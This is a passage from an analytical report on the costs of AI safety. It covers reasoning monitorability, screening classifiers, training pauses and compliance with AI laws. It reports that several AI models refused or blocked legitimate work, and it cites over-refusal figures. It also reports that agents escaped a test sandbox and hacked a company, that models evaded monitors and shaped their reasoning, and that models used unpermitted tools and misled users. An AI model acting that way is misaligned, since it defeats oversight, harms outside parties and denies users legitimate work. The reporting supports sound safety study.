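- In some, researchers change the situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer.
- Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
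- The rest use results that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict the result.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

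The researchers then trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as the smallest. They gave every model the same further training in mathematics, science and programming, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. They then compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on standard tests.

At equal ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations, which a monitor that reads only text cannot see.

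The small model also needs more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000 units, so the tax is 60%. OpenAI's announcement charts the tradeoff across many model sizes and reasoning levels but does not reduce it to one percentage.

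OpenAI also describes the tax as lost capability. A developer with extra computing power could let the large model reason for longer, or switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer still. The smaller model would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor.

The study has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was well off the trend. OpenAI also measured the models' ability on the same kinds of task it had trained them on. The study left out waiting time, which matters to customers and may be longer when a model writes eight times as many tokens.

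This cost may be harder to reduce than the cost of classifiers, which Anthropic lowered by finding a cheaper way to get information that was already inside the model. A developer that accepts the monitorability tax gives up some of the advantage of a larger model, and that advantage may grow as models learn to do more without writing anything down. However, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer also helped the monitor, and a developer can reserve that step for suspicious cases.

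### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with the company's earlier models. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes wrote down none. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the gap in monitorability closed, although a gap remained in a few tests. A developer might therefore recover some monitorability by making Astra reason for longer, but would have to pay for the extra computing.

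Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without it, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve problems that take 3.6 minutes.

A further test measured how well the models could control the form of their reasoning when told to, for example by writing it all in lowercase. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. This worries OpenAI because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it evaded monitors more often than Sol did, particularly monitors with access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions usually performed much better.

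Most of these tests instructed the model to misbehave, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests found it more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits. Those results are somewhat reassuring, but when a model is harder to monitor, it is also harder to check why it behaved well in a test.

OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI has also said that it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

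The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same part of the network several times. This is cheaper to run, but each pass leaves no readable text. If such a design reduces monitorability, the cost of avoiding it for safety is the savings the developer gives up. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the design do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but they may still have contributed to the shorter reasoning.

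Anthropic may have the same problem as OpenAI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Further training might restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it improved monitoring of ordinary models on three benchmarks. If it also works on the largest models, developers could replace part of the recurring cost of monitoring with a one-off training cost. Astra is harder to fix than a model that researchers have degraded on purpose,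 because OpenAI is still investigating what went wrong.

OpenAI is also considering monitors that read activations instead of text, which could cost as little as Anthropic's probes. But probes are trained on labelled examples, and it is easier to write thousands of examples of weapons questions than to collect reliable examples of a model deceiving its developers.

### Uses that customers lose

Customers bear some of the cost of screening when it stops them from using a model for legitimate work. The most familiar form is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. In the companies' own tests, the newest models themselves rarely do this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, and in September it said that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI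 found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

The classifiers around the models are now a bigger source of lost uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for a small group of approved organisations, initially in cybersecurity. When Fable's classifiers flag a request as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as possible distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Distillation means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic presents the distillation check as a safety measure, because a copied model might lack safeguards, but it also protects the company's business.

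The classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in Anthropic's earlier study, because a session can contain many queries. If a session contains 20 queries and each has a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions will be interrupted at least once.

The average also hides who is most affected. Most people never saw a classifier intervene, but Anthropic diverted most requests in biology and chemistry. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and no longer trusted that to be enough. The range of blocked work had therefore grown, even though the cost of checking a conversation had fallen. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" because it had prioritized an early and safe release over precision.

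How large this loss looks depends on the comparison. If the alternative was Mythos 5, Fable customers lost the best available answer in up to 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that "the alternative to Fable was never Mythos" because Anthropic would not have sold the unrestricted model to everyone. On that view, without the classifiers customers would have used Opus all the time, so the classifiers gave most of them access to a better model.

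That is a good argument about Anthropic's decision, but it holds only if the company would otherwise have held the model back. A less cautious competitor might release a similar model without the classifiers, and a biologist would still have a reason to switch to it.

There is some evidence of blocked work. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a research institute within the Gates Foundation. He reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had switched him away from Fable 5. This single complaint, relayed by a minor outlet, shows that the problem can affect public-health researchers, but not how often it does.

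Evidence of lost customers is harder to find. Anthropic published how often the classifiers intervened, but those rates don't measure how many people gave up on a project or moved to a competitor. Anthropic's own loss may have been small at first, since it expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could easily serve. A company short of computing capacity loses little revenue when a few customers leave, even if the harm to those customers is large.

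Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers of the restricted version paid full price for a product that did less. Anthropic also began storing all business traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks. This could be costly for a hospital or law firm with strict rules about confidential data.

By September, Anthropic had restored some of the lost uses. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5. Every customer could also use Fable 5.1 to search source code for security flaws. The biological safeguards stayed the same.

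For other restricted work, researchers in the life sciences can apply for access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. Approval lets applicants do the restricted work, but they have to prepare each application and Anthropic has to check it. Applying may be harder for a small laboratory than for a large drug company. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in a company's code and suggest repairs. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without direct access to the model.

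OpenAI has tried a different way to reduce the loss. It trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, including on subjects that have both harmful and legitimate uses. Most people then keep more of the model's abilities, while the flagged users, some of whom were probably flagged by mistake, have access to fewer of them.

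## The cost of pausing training and withholding models

A company that cannot make a model safe enough through training and screening can stop work on it, or finish it and keep it from customers. Both cost time, and before 2026 there was little evidence of how much. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer was the first time it had halted any development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or delayed several pieces of work:

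| Company | What it stopped or withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for customers | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
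| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

### What the companies stopped

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, then went ahead with smaller training runs under stricter controls and kept its largest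 run on hold. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experiments when the largest run restarted on 28 August.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web. The pause therefore produced something useful to people outside OpenAI.

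GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case, because OpenAI had a model to sell and decided not to release it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than its predecessor, but it sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission for and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI can still train later models from the same base, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), so it has not lost all the work.

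Anthropic acted without a new incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes its August pause, which covered some of the simulated tasks on which models practise. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

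Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on Anthropic's stock market listing, points out that only the company knew the original November date and only it decides when the work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. One reason to think the delay was real is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

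### An estimate of what a delay costs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote only of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4–15 million of computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that estimate does not include the cost of pausing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors, but gave no figure.

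A rough estimate has three parts:

cost of delay = idle chips + profit that arrives late + profit from customers who leave

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. The real cost was probably well below that, because chips that are not training one model can train or test another.

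The second part is easy to exaggerate. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which is about $2.7 billion every two weeks. OpenAI kept earning that revenue during the pause because customers still paid for existing models. The pause delayed only the extra revenue that a better model would bring. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $7 billion a year, and half of that were profit after the cost of running it, a two-week delay would cost about $134 million in profit.

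The same assumptions give these figures for longer and shorter delays at a company of OpenAI's size:

| Delay | Idle chips, at most | Profit that arrives late | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $79 million | $105 million | 9% |
| Two weeks | $101 million | $134 million | 12% |
| Six weeks | $302 million | $403 million | 35% |
| Four months | $864 million | $1.15 billion | 100% |

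A two-week pause costs at most $235 million, or about 0.3% of a year's revenue. If the new model raised revenue by 30% rather than 10%, the delayed profit would triple, and the total would be about $500 million. Withholding a finished model ties up no training chips, so the only cost is the delayed profit.

The last column compares each delay with the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models trail the best closed models by roughly four months, so a developer has a lead of about that long before customers can get something similar much more cheaply. A two-week delay would use up a small part of that lead, and a four-month delay would use up all of it. This assumes that open-weight developers keep their pace when the leader slows down. If they learn partly by copying the leader's models, they will slow down too, and the lead will shrink by less.

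Other closed models are a nearer threat. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is one month ahead of its closest rival, a two-week delay gives up half its lead. He also said in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

The third part, customers who leave, could be larger than the other two combined. If customers who account for 1% of OpenAI's revenue moved to a competitor for a year, the company would lose $700 million in revenue and, at the same margin, $350 million in profit. No public figures show how many customers have left because of a pause.

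Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus.

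The same delay also costs more as development speeds up. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

### Why one company's delay costs more than everyone's

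Suppose five companies each earn $50 billion a year. If one of them delays its next model and 5% of its business moves to the others, it loses $2.5 billion a year and the industry loses nothing. If all five delay together, customers have no better model to switch to, and each company loses only the extra revenue from a few weeks of a better product.

According to etnet's *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026), Bloomberg's research arm made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it expects delays and repeated retraining to cost more when comparable models are already on the market.

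The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a 2026 mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The winner gains a great deal, but an unsafe system harms every firm, including those that never entered the race. The more firms there are, the larger the share of its resources each puts into speed.

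A much simpler race with invented numbers gives the same results. Each firm spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 1. With n identical firms, each does best by choosing

x = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

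Two firms therefore spend a fifth of their resources on speed, and ten spend nearly a third.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm of racing | Value of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | about 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With five firms, each expects to lose by racing. A firm that drops out expects to lose even more, because the other four keep racing and it still suffers if they cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found the same result in their fuller model. This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

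Their most useful result for the question of pauses is that a firm can gain by binding itself to go slower. Suppose one of two firms binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%. Its rival has less to fear from being slow, so the rival's best choice falls to about 15%. The chance of disaster drops from 20% to 13%. The cautious firm wins less often, but its expected value rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38.

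The promise has to be hard to break, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm could increase its value further, to 0.27, by quietly raising its own share to 18%. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down, which is the weakness of a pause that outsiders cannot verify.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. In its model, the size of the disaster doesn't affect when the racers deploy, because both suffer equally whoever goes first. In the simple race above, doubling the size of the disaster lowers its probability from 29% to 21% when five firms compete. The results differ because a firm in the simple race can reduce the danger by being more careful, while a racer who waits in the other model is just as exposed to its rival's mistakes. Whether fear of a disaster slows a real race therefore depends on how much of the danger developers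 think they control.

### Whether speed and safety use the same resources

These models assume that a firm cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. Anthropic's reassigned engineers fit this assumption well, as does OpenAI's new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If a training run has a fixed budget of 120 units of inference compute, monitoring at that rate uses 20 and leaves 100 for the run.

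Other evidence fits it less well. OpenAI found the flaws in its research environments by having capable agents attack them, and it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so better models make safety work cheaper. Astra was also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better behaved in OpenAI's tests. When OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. GPT-6.1 Astra, however, became more persistent and somewhat less respectful of limits. An assistant that misleads its users about what it has done is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so some of the work needed to fix it would have paid for itself.

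The assumption is probably about right over a few months, because a company has a fixed number of experienced researchers and chips. It is weaker over several years, because a company can hire people and buy chips, and Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion from its listing. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that giving firms more resources can sometimes improve safety, especially when there are few firms, since each can then do more of both. For the same reason, restricting computing power can reduce safety.

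*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* examines when cheaper computing would improve safety. It summarises a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu as part of the Modeling Cooperation research project. Developers in this model also divide their spending between safety and performance, but more capable systems may be harder to make safe. Among identical developers, cheaper computing improves safety only if spending more on both increases safety faster than performance.

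For example, suppose doubling both budgets makes a model 50% more capable. If doubling them also raises the level of safety by 70%, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely. If safety rises by only 20% because the stronger model is much harder to control, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely, and anything that makes development slower or more expensive reduces the risk. Nobody has measured which case describes frontier AI. The Astra result looks more like the first case and the GPT-6.1 result more like the second, but two models from one company are weak evidence.

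In the same model, safety is highest when one developer is far ahead and feels little pressure. It can be especially low when the leader has only a small advantage, because the laggards may cut safety to catch up. A leader that pauses for a few weeks and stays well ahead uses some of its lead to improve safety, but one that pauses until its rivals are almost level may encourage them to take more risks.

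### Dropped pledges and plans to slow down together

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them.

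Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on that argument. If things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead and 60% of the time with anyone else, then stopping alone is a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The argument depends on these two percentages, and a company is likely to overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

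The race model suggests that giving up the pledge also had a drawback, because a firm that promises to slow down only when convenient gives competitors less reason to slow down. But if no competitor believed the pledge, it would have had little effect on them anyway. Nine months after dropping it, Anthropic delayed its next model, so the company is evidently still willing to pause for a few weeks while it remains near the front.

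In September, Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to ask the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress, that governments cooperate internationally, and that outside evaluators work inside the companies. He had dismissed the 2023 call for a pause as premature. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in August for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

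In his November essay, Amodei turned part of this into a rule for Anthropic. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

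The difference is large for a company that releases often. With four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for a total of 56 days. A 60-day wait would do so for 240 days and a 90-day wait for 360, so the company would almost always be doing that research with an older model. A firm that accepted this alone could fall behind quickly, which is a good reason for Amodei to want a law that binds every frontier developer. Such a law would also give rivals the assurance that a voluntary pause lacks.

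Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards for stronger models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

A national law would not bind foreign competitors. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai rejects a pause by a single laboratory, because that laboratory would fall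 behind without making AI much safer. It proposes a pause that takes effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

If Lifland is right about the time needed, the cost of a two-week or six-week pause is a poor guide to the cost of a slowdown long enough to work. A five-year pause would cost far more than 130 times as much as a two-week one if the companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres that then stood idle, though it might cost less if they could sell the computing power for other uses.

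### The benefits that arrive late

Delays also harm people outside AI companies. If a better model would help scientists develop a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay in the treatment would mean about 11,500 more deaths. Amodei opposes a complete stop, citing both the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful systems first.

That calculation holds only if delaying the model also delays the treatment. Clinical trials and regulatory approval take years, and faster laboratory work may only mean a longer wait for them. When one developer delays its next model, most scientists can also keep using existing ones, including those of other companies. A worldwide pause lasting years would remove that alternative, so the argument from lost benefits is much stronger against such a pause.

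Some of the lost benefits are safety benefits. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. Defenders can use a capable model to find flaws like the one in Brotli, but while they wait for access, attackers may find the same flaws by other means.

In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the choice as accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% in return for insurance against AI's risks. An economy growing at 10% a year becomes about 2.6 times as large in a decade. At 9%, it reaches that size about a year later. The growth rates are his illustration, and he offered no evidence that giving up one percentage point would provide enough protection.

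One commenter rejected the importance he gave to growth, citing an essay in which Paul Christiano argued that material progress must reach a limit long before human society ends. On that view, reaching the limit a year earlier matters little compared with the chance of never reaching it. This is persuasive if a delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but the delay would still harm people who are ill now and would have been cured during the extra year.

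## The cost of complying with AI safety laws

Companies adopted most of the safety measures described so far voluntarily and could stop paying for them. When a law requires a measure, a company also has to interpret the law, document its work and sometimes pay an outsider to check it. Nobody can directly observe how much of this the company would have done without the law, so analysts estimate the added cost, usually before the law takes effect.

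### How analysts estimate the cost

The basic calculation is

total cost = firms covered × (hours × hourly wage + outside fees) × (1 − s)

where s is the share that firms would have spent without the law, often called "business as usual".

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used a version of this for the EU AI Act, which was then a proposal. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They took a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to build and estimated the work needed for five duties:

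| Duty | Hours | Cost at €32 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and improving training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Keeping documents and records | 37 | €1,190 |
| Giving information to users | 113 | €3,627 |
| Arranging human oversight | 27 | €864 |
| Testing robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 |
| Total | 343 | €10,977 |

The estimate includes €500 for extra data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for an employee working one day a week on compliance. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the price of the system. By 2025, firms would be doing an estimated 36% of this work anyway, which left an added cost of €18,629, or 11% of the price.

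The team extended its estimate from one system to the whole EU by counting systems instead of firms. In its higher forecast, the EU would spend €66 billion on AI in 2025, enough for about 390,000 systems at €170,000 each. The team assumed that the law's main duties would cover 10% of them, or about 39,000 systems. At €18,629 per system, the cost in 2025 would be about €726 million.

Each number in this calculation is partly a guess. Experts at the team's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At €64 an hour, the cost per system would rise to about €53,000, or 31% of its price, before subtracting business-as-usual costs. The team also compared a yearly cost with the one-time price of building a system. If the work recurs in full every year, 17% understates the burden on a system that stays in use for several years.

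### How 17% became €31 billion

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists the duties of providers, which include running a quality management system, registering the product, having it assessed before sale and monitoring it afterwards. A quality management system consists of written procedures for how a company designs, tests and corrects its products.

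ITIF is an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at its Center for Data Innovation, forecast that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20% (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* also presented the 17% as a share of all AI investment.

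CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to every AI system in Europe, though most would not be high-risk, and had ignored what firms already did. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecasts of EU spending on AI for 2021–2025 add up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. If only 10% of systems are covered and what firms would spend anyway is subtracted, the five-year total is €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth as much.

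Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, questioned the 10% figure as a member of the European Parliament because the law defines high risk broadly. Mueller argued that sectors making up about 35% of the economy were high-risk. CEPS replied that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who gets in, but not a timetable planner. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the study's method would put the cost at about €8.5 billion over five years.

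Mueller had a better case on small firms. He wrote that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS said its own numbers were different, but they add up to nearly the same amount. Its study puts the cost of setting up a quality management system and bringing one product to market at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year. That comes to at most €401,450, the total the study gives for the first year of a firm with 100 employees. CEPS was right that this total applies only to a firm without such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the cost of the system out of their own assessment because most companies making AI already had one.

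The European Commission's official estimate was lower still. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total at €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. A table published with the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* gives one-off costs of €6,000–7,000 per application, about 4% of €170,000. The board, which reviews the Commission's assessments, gave this one a negative opinion at one stage.

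In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, that the law should be loosened. If the €31 billion in her title, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, is Mueller's larger number, it was still being used more than four years after CEPS corrected it.

### The 2026 amendments and the rules for general-purpose models

By 2025 the European Commission accepted that compliance could cost more than it had planned. Technical standards, national authorities and the bodies meant to check products were all late, so firms were preparing for duties whose details did not yet exist. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, drop some registration and monitoring requirements, and let more mid-sized companies use simplified paperwork. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital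 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the final version took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission projected savings of €297–433 million from the proposal, without stating over what period. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation alone. These savings are close to the €100–500 million that the Commission had expected the whole law to cost. Unless the periods or the firms covered differ a lot, its first estimate was probably too low or its savings estimate is too high. The Commission did no full impact assessment of the amendments because it considered them technical. The "up to €5 billion" in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) covers a much wider package of digital laws.

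Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that already apply. The EU added these duties after ChatGPT appeared, so the 2021 figures do not include them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, the code of practice for these models calls for developers of the riskiest ones to write a safety framework, assess and reduce each model's risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so developers have more to test than under American laws. The EU also sets its threshold at 10^25 calculations in training, a tenth of California's.

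### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They must:

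- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and update it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before release, including the results of its risk assessment;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger;
- give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns.

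Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also applies only to developers of very powerful models. They must publish a safety plan, assess risks and take measures to reduce them, and report incidents within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement before the bills became law.

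Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the large companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the final bill partly for that reason. In the formula above, s is therefore high for these companies, and the added cost may be mostly legal review and reporting. Brookings gives no dollar estimate of the law's cost.

Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At the roughly $100 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, that is about $33,000 per company. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that several trade groups called the estimate far too low and that the head of a cryptocurrency payments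 company put the cost at $570,000–815,500 a year. She does not run a frontier laboratory, so this is an outsider's guess, but even $815,500 is only 0.0016% of $50 billion in revenue.

### California's privacy rules and the language-model estimates

California's privacy rules apply to far more companies. Under the version Rinehart examined in March 2025, firms that handle personal data in risky ways must write a risk assessment. Firms that use software for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, must tell those people and let them opt out.

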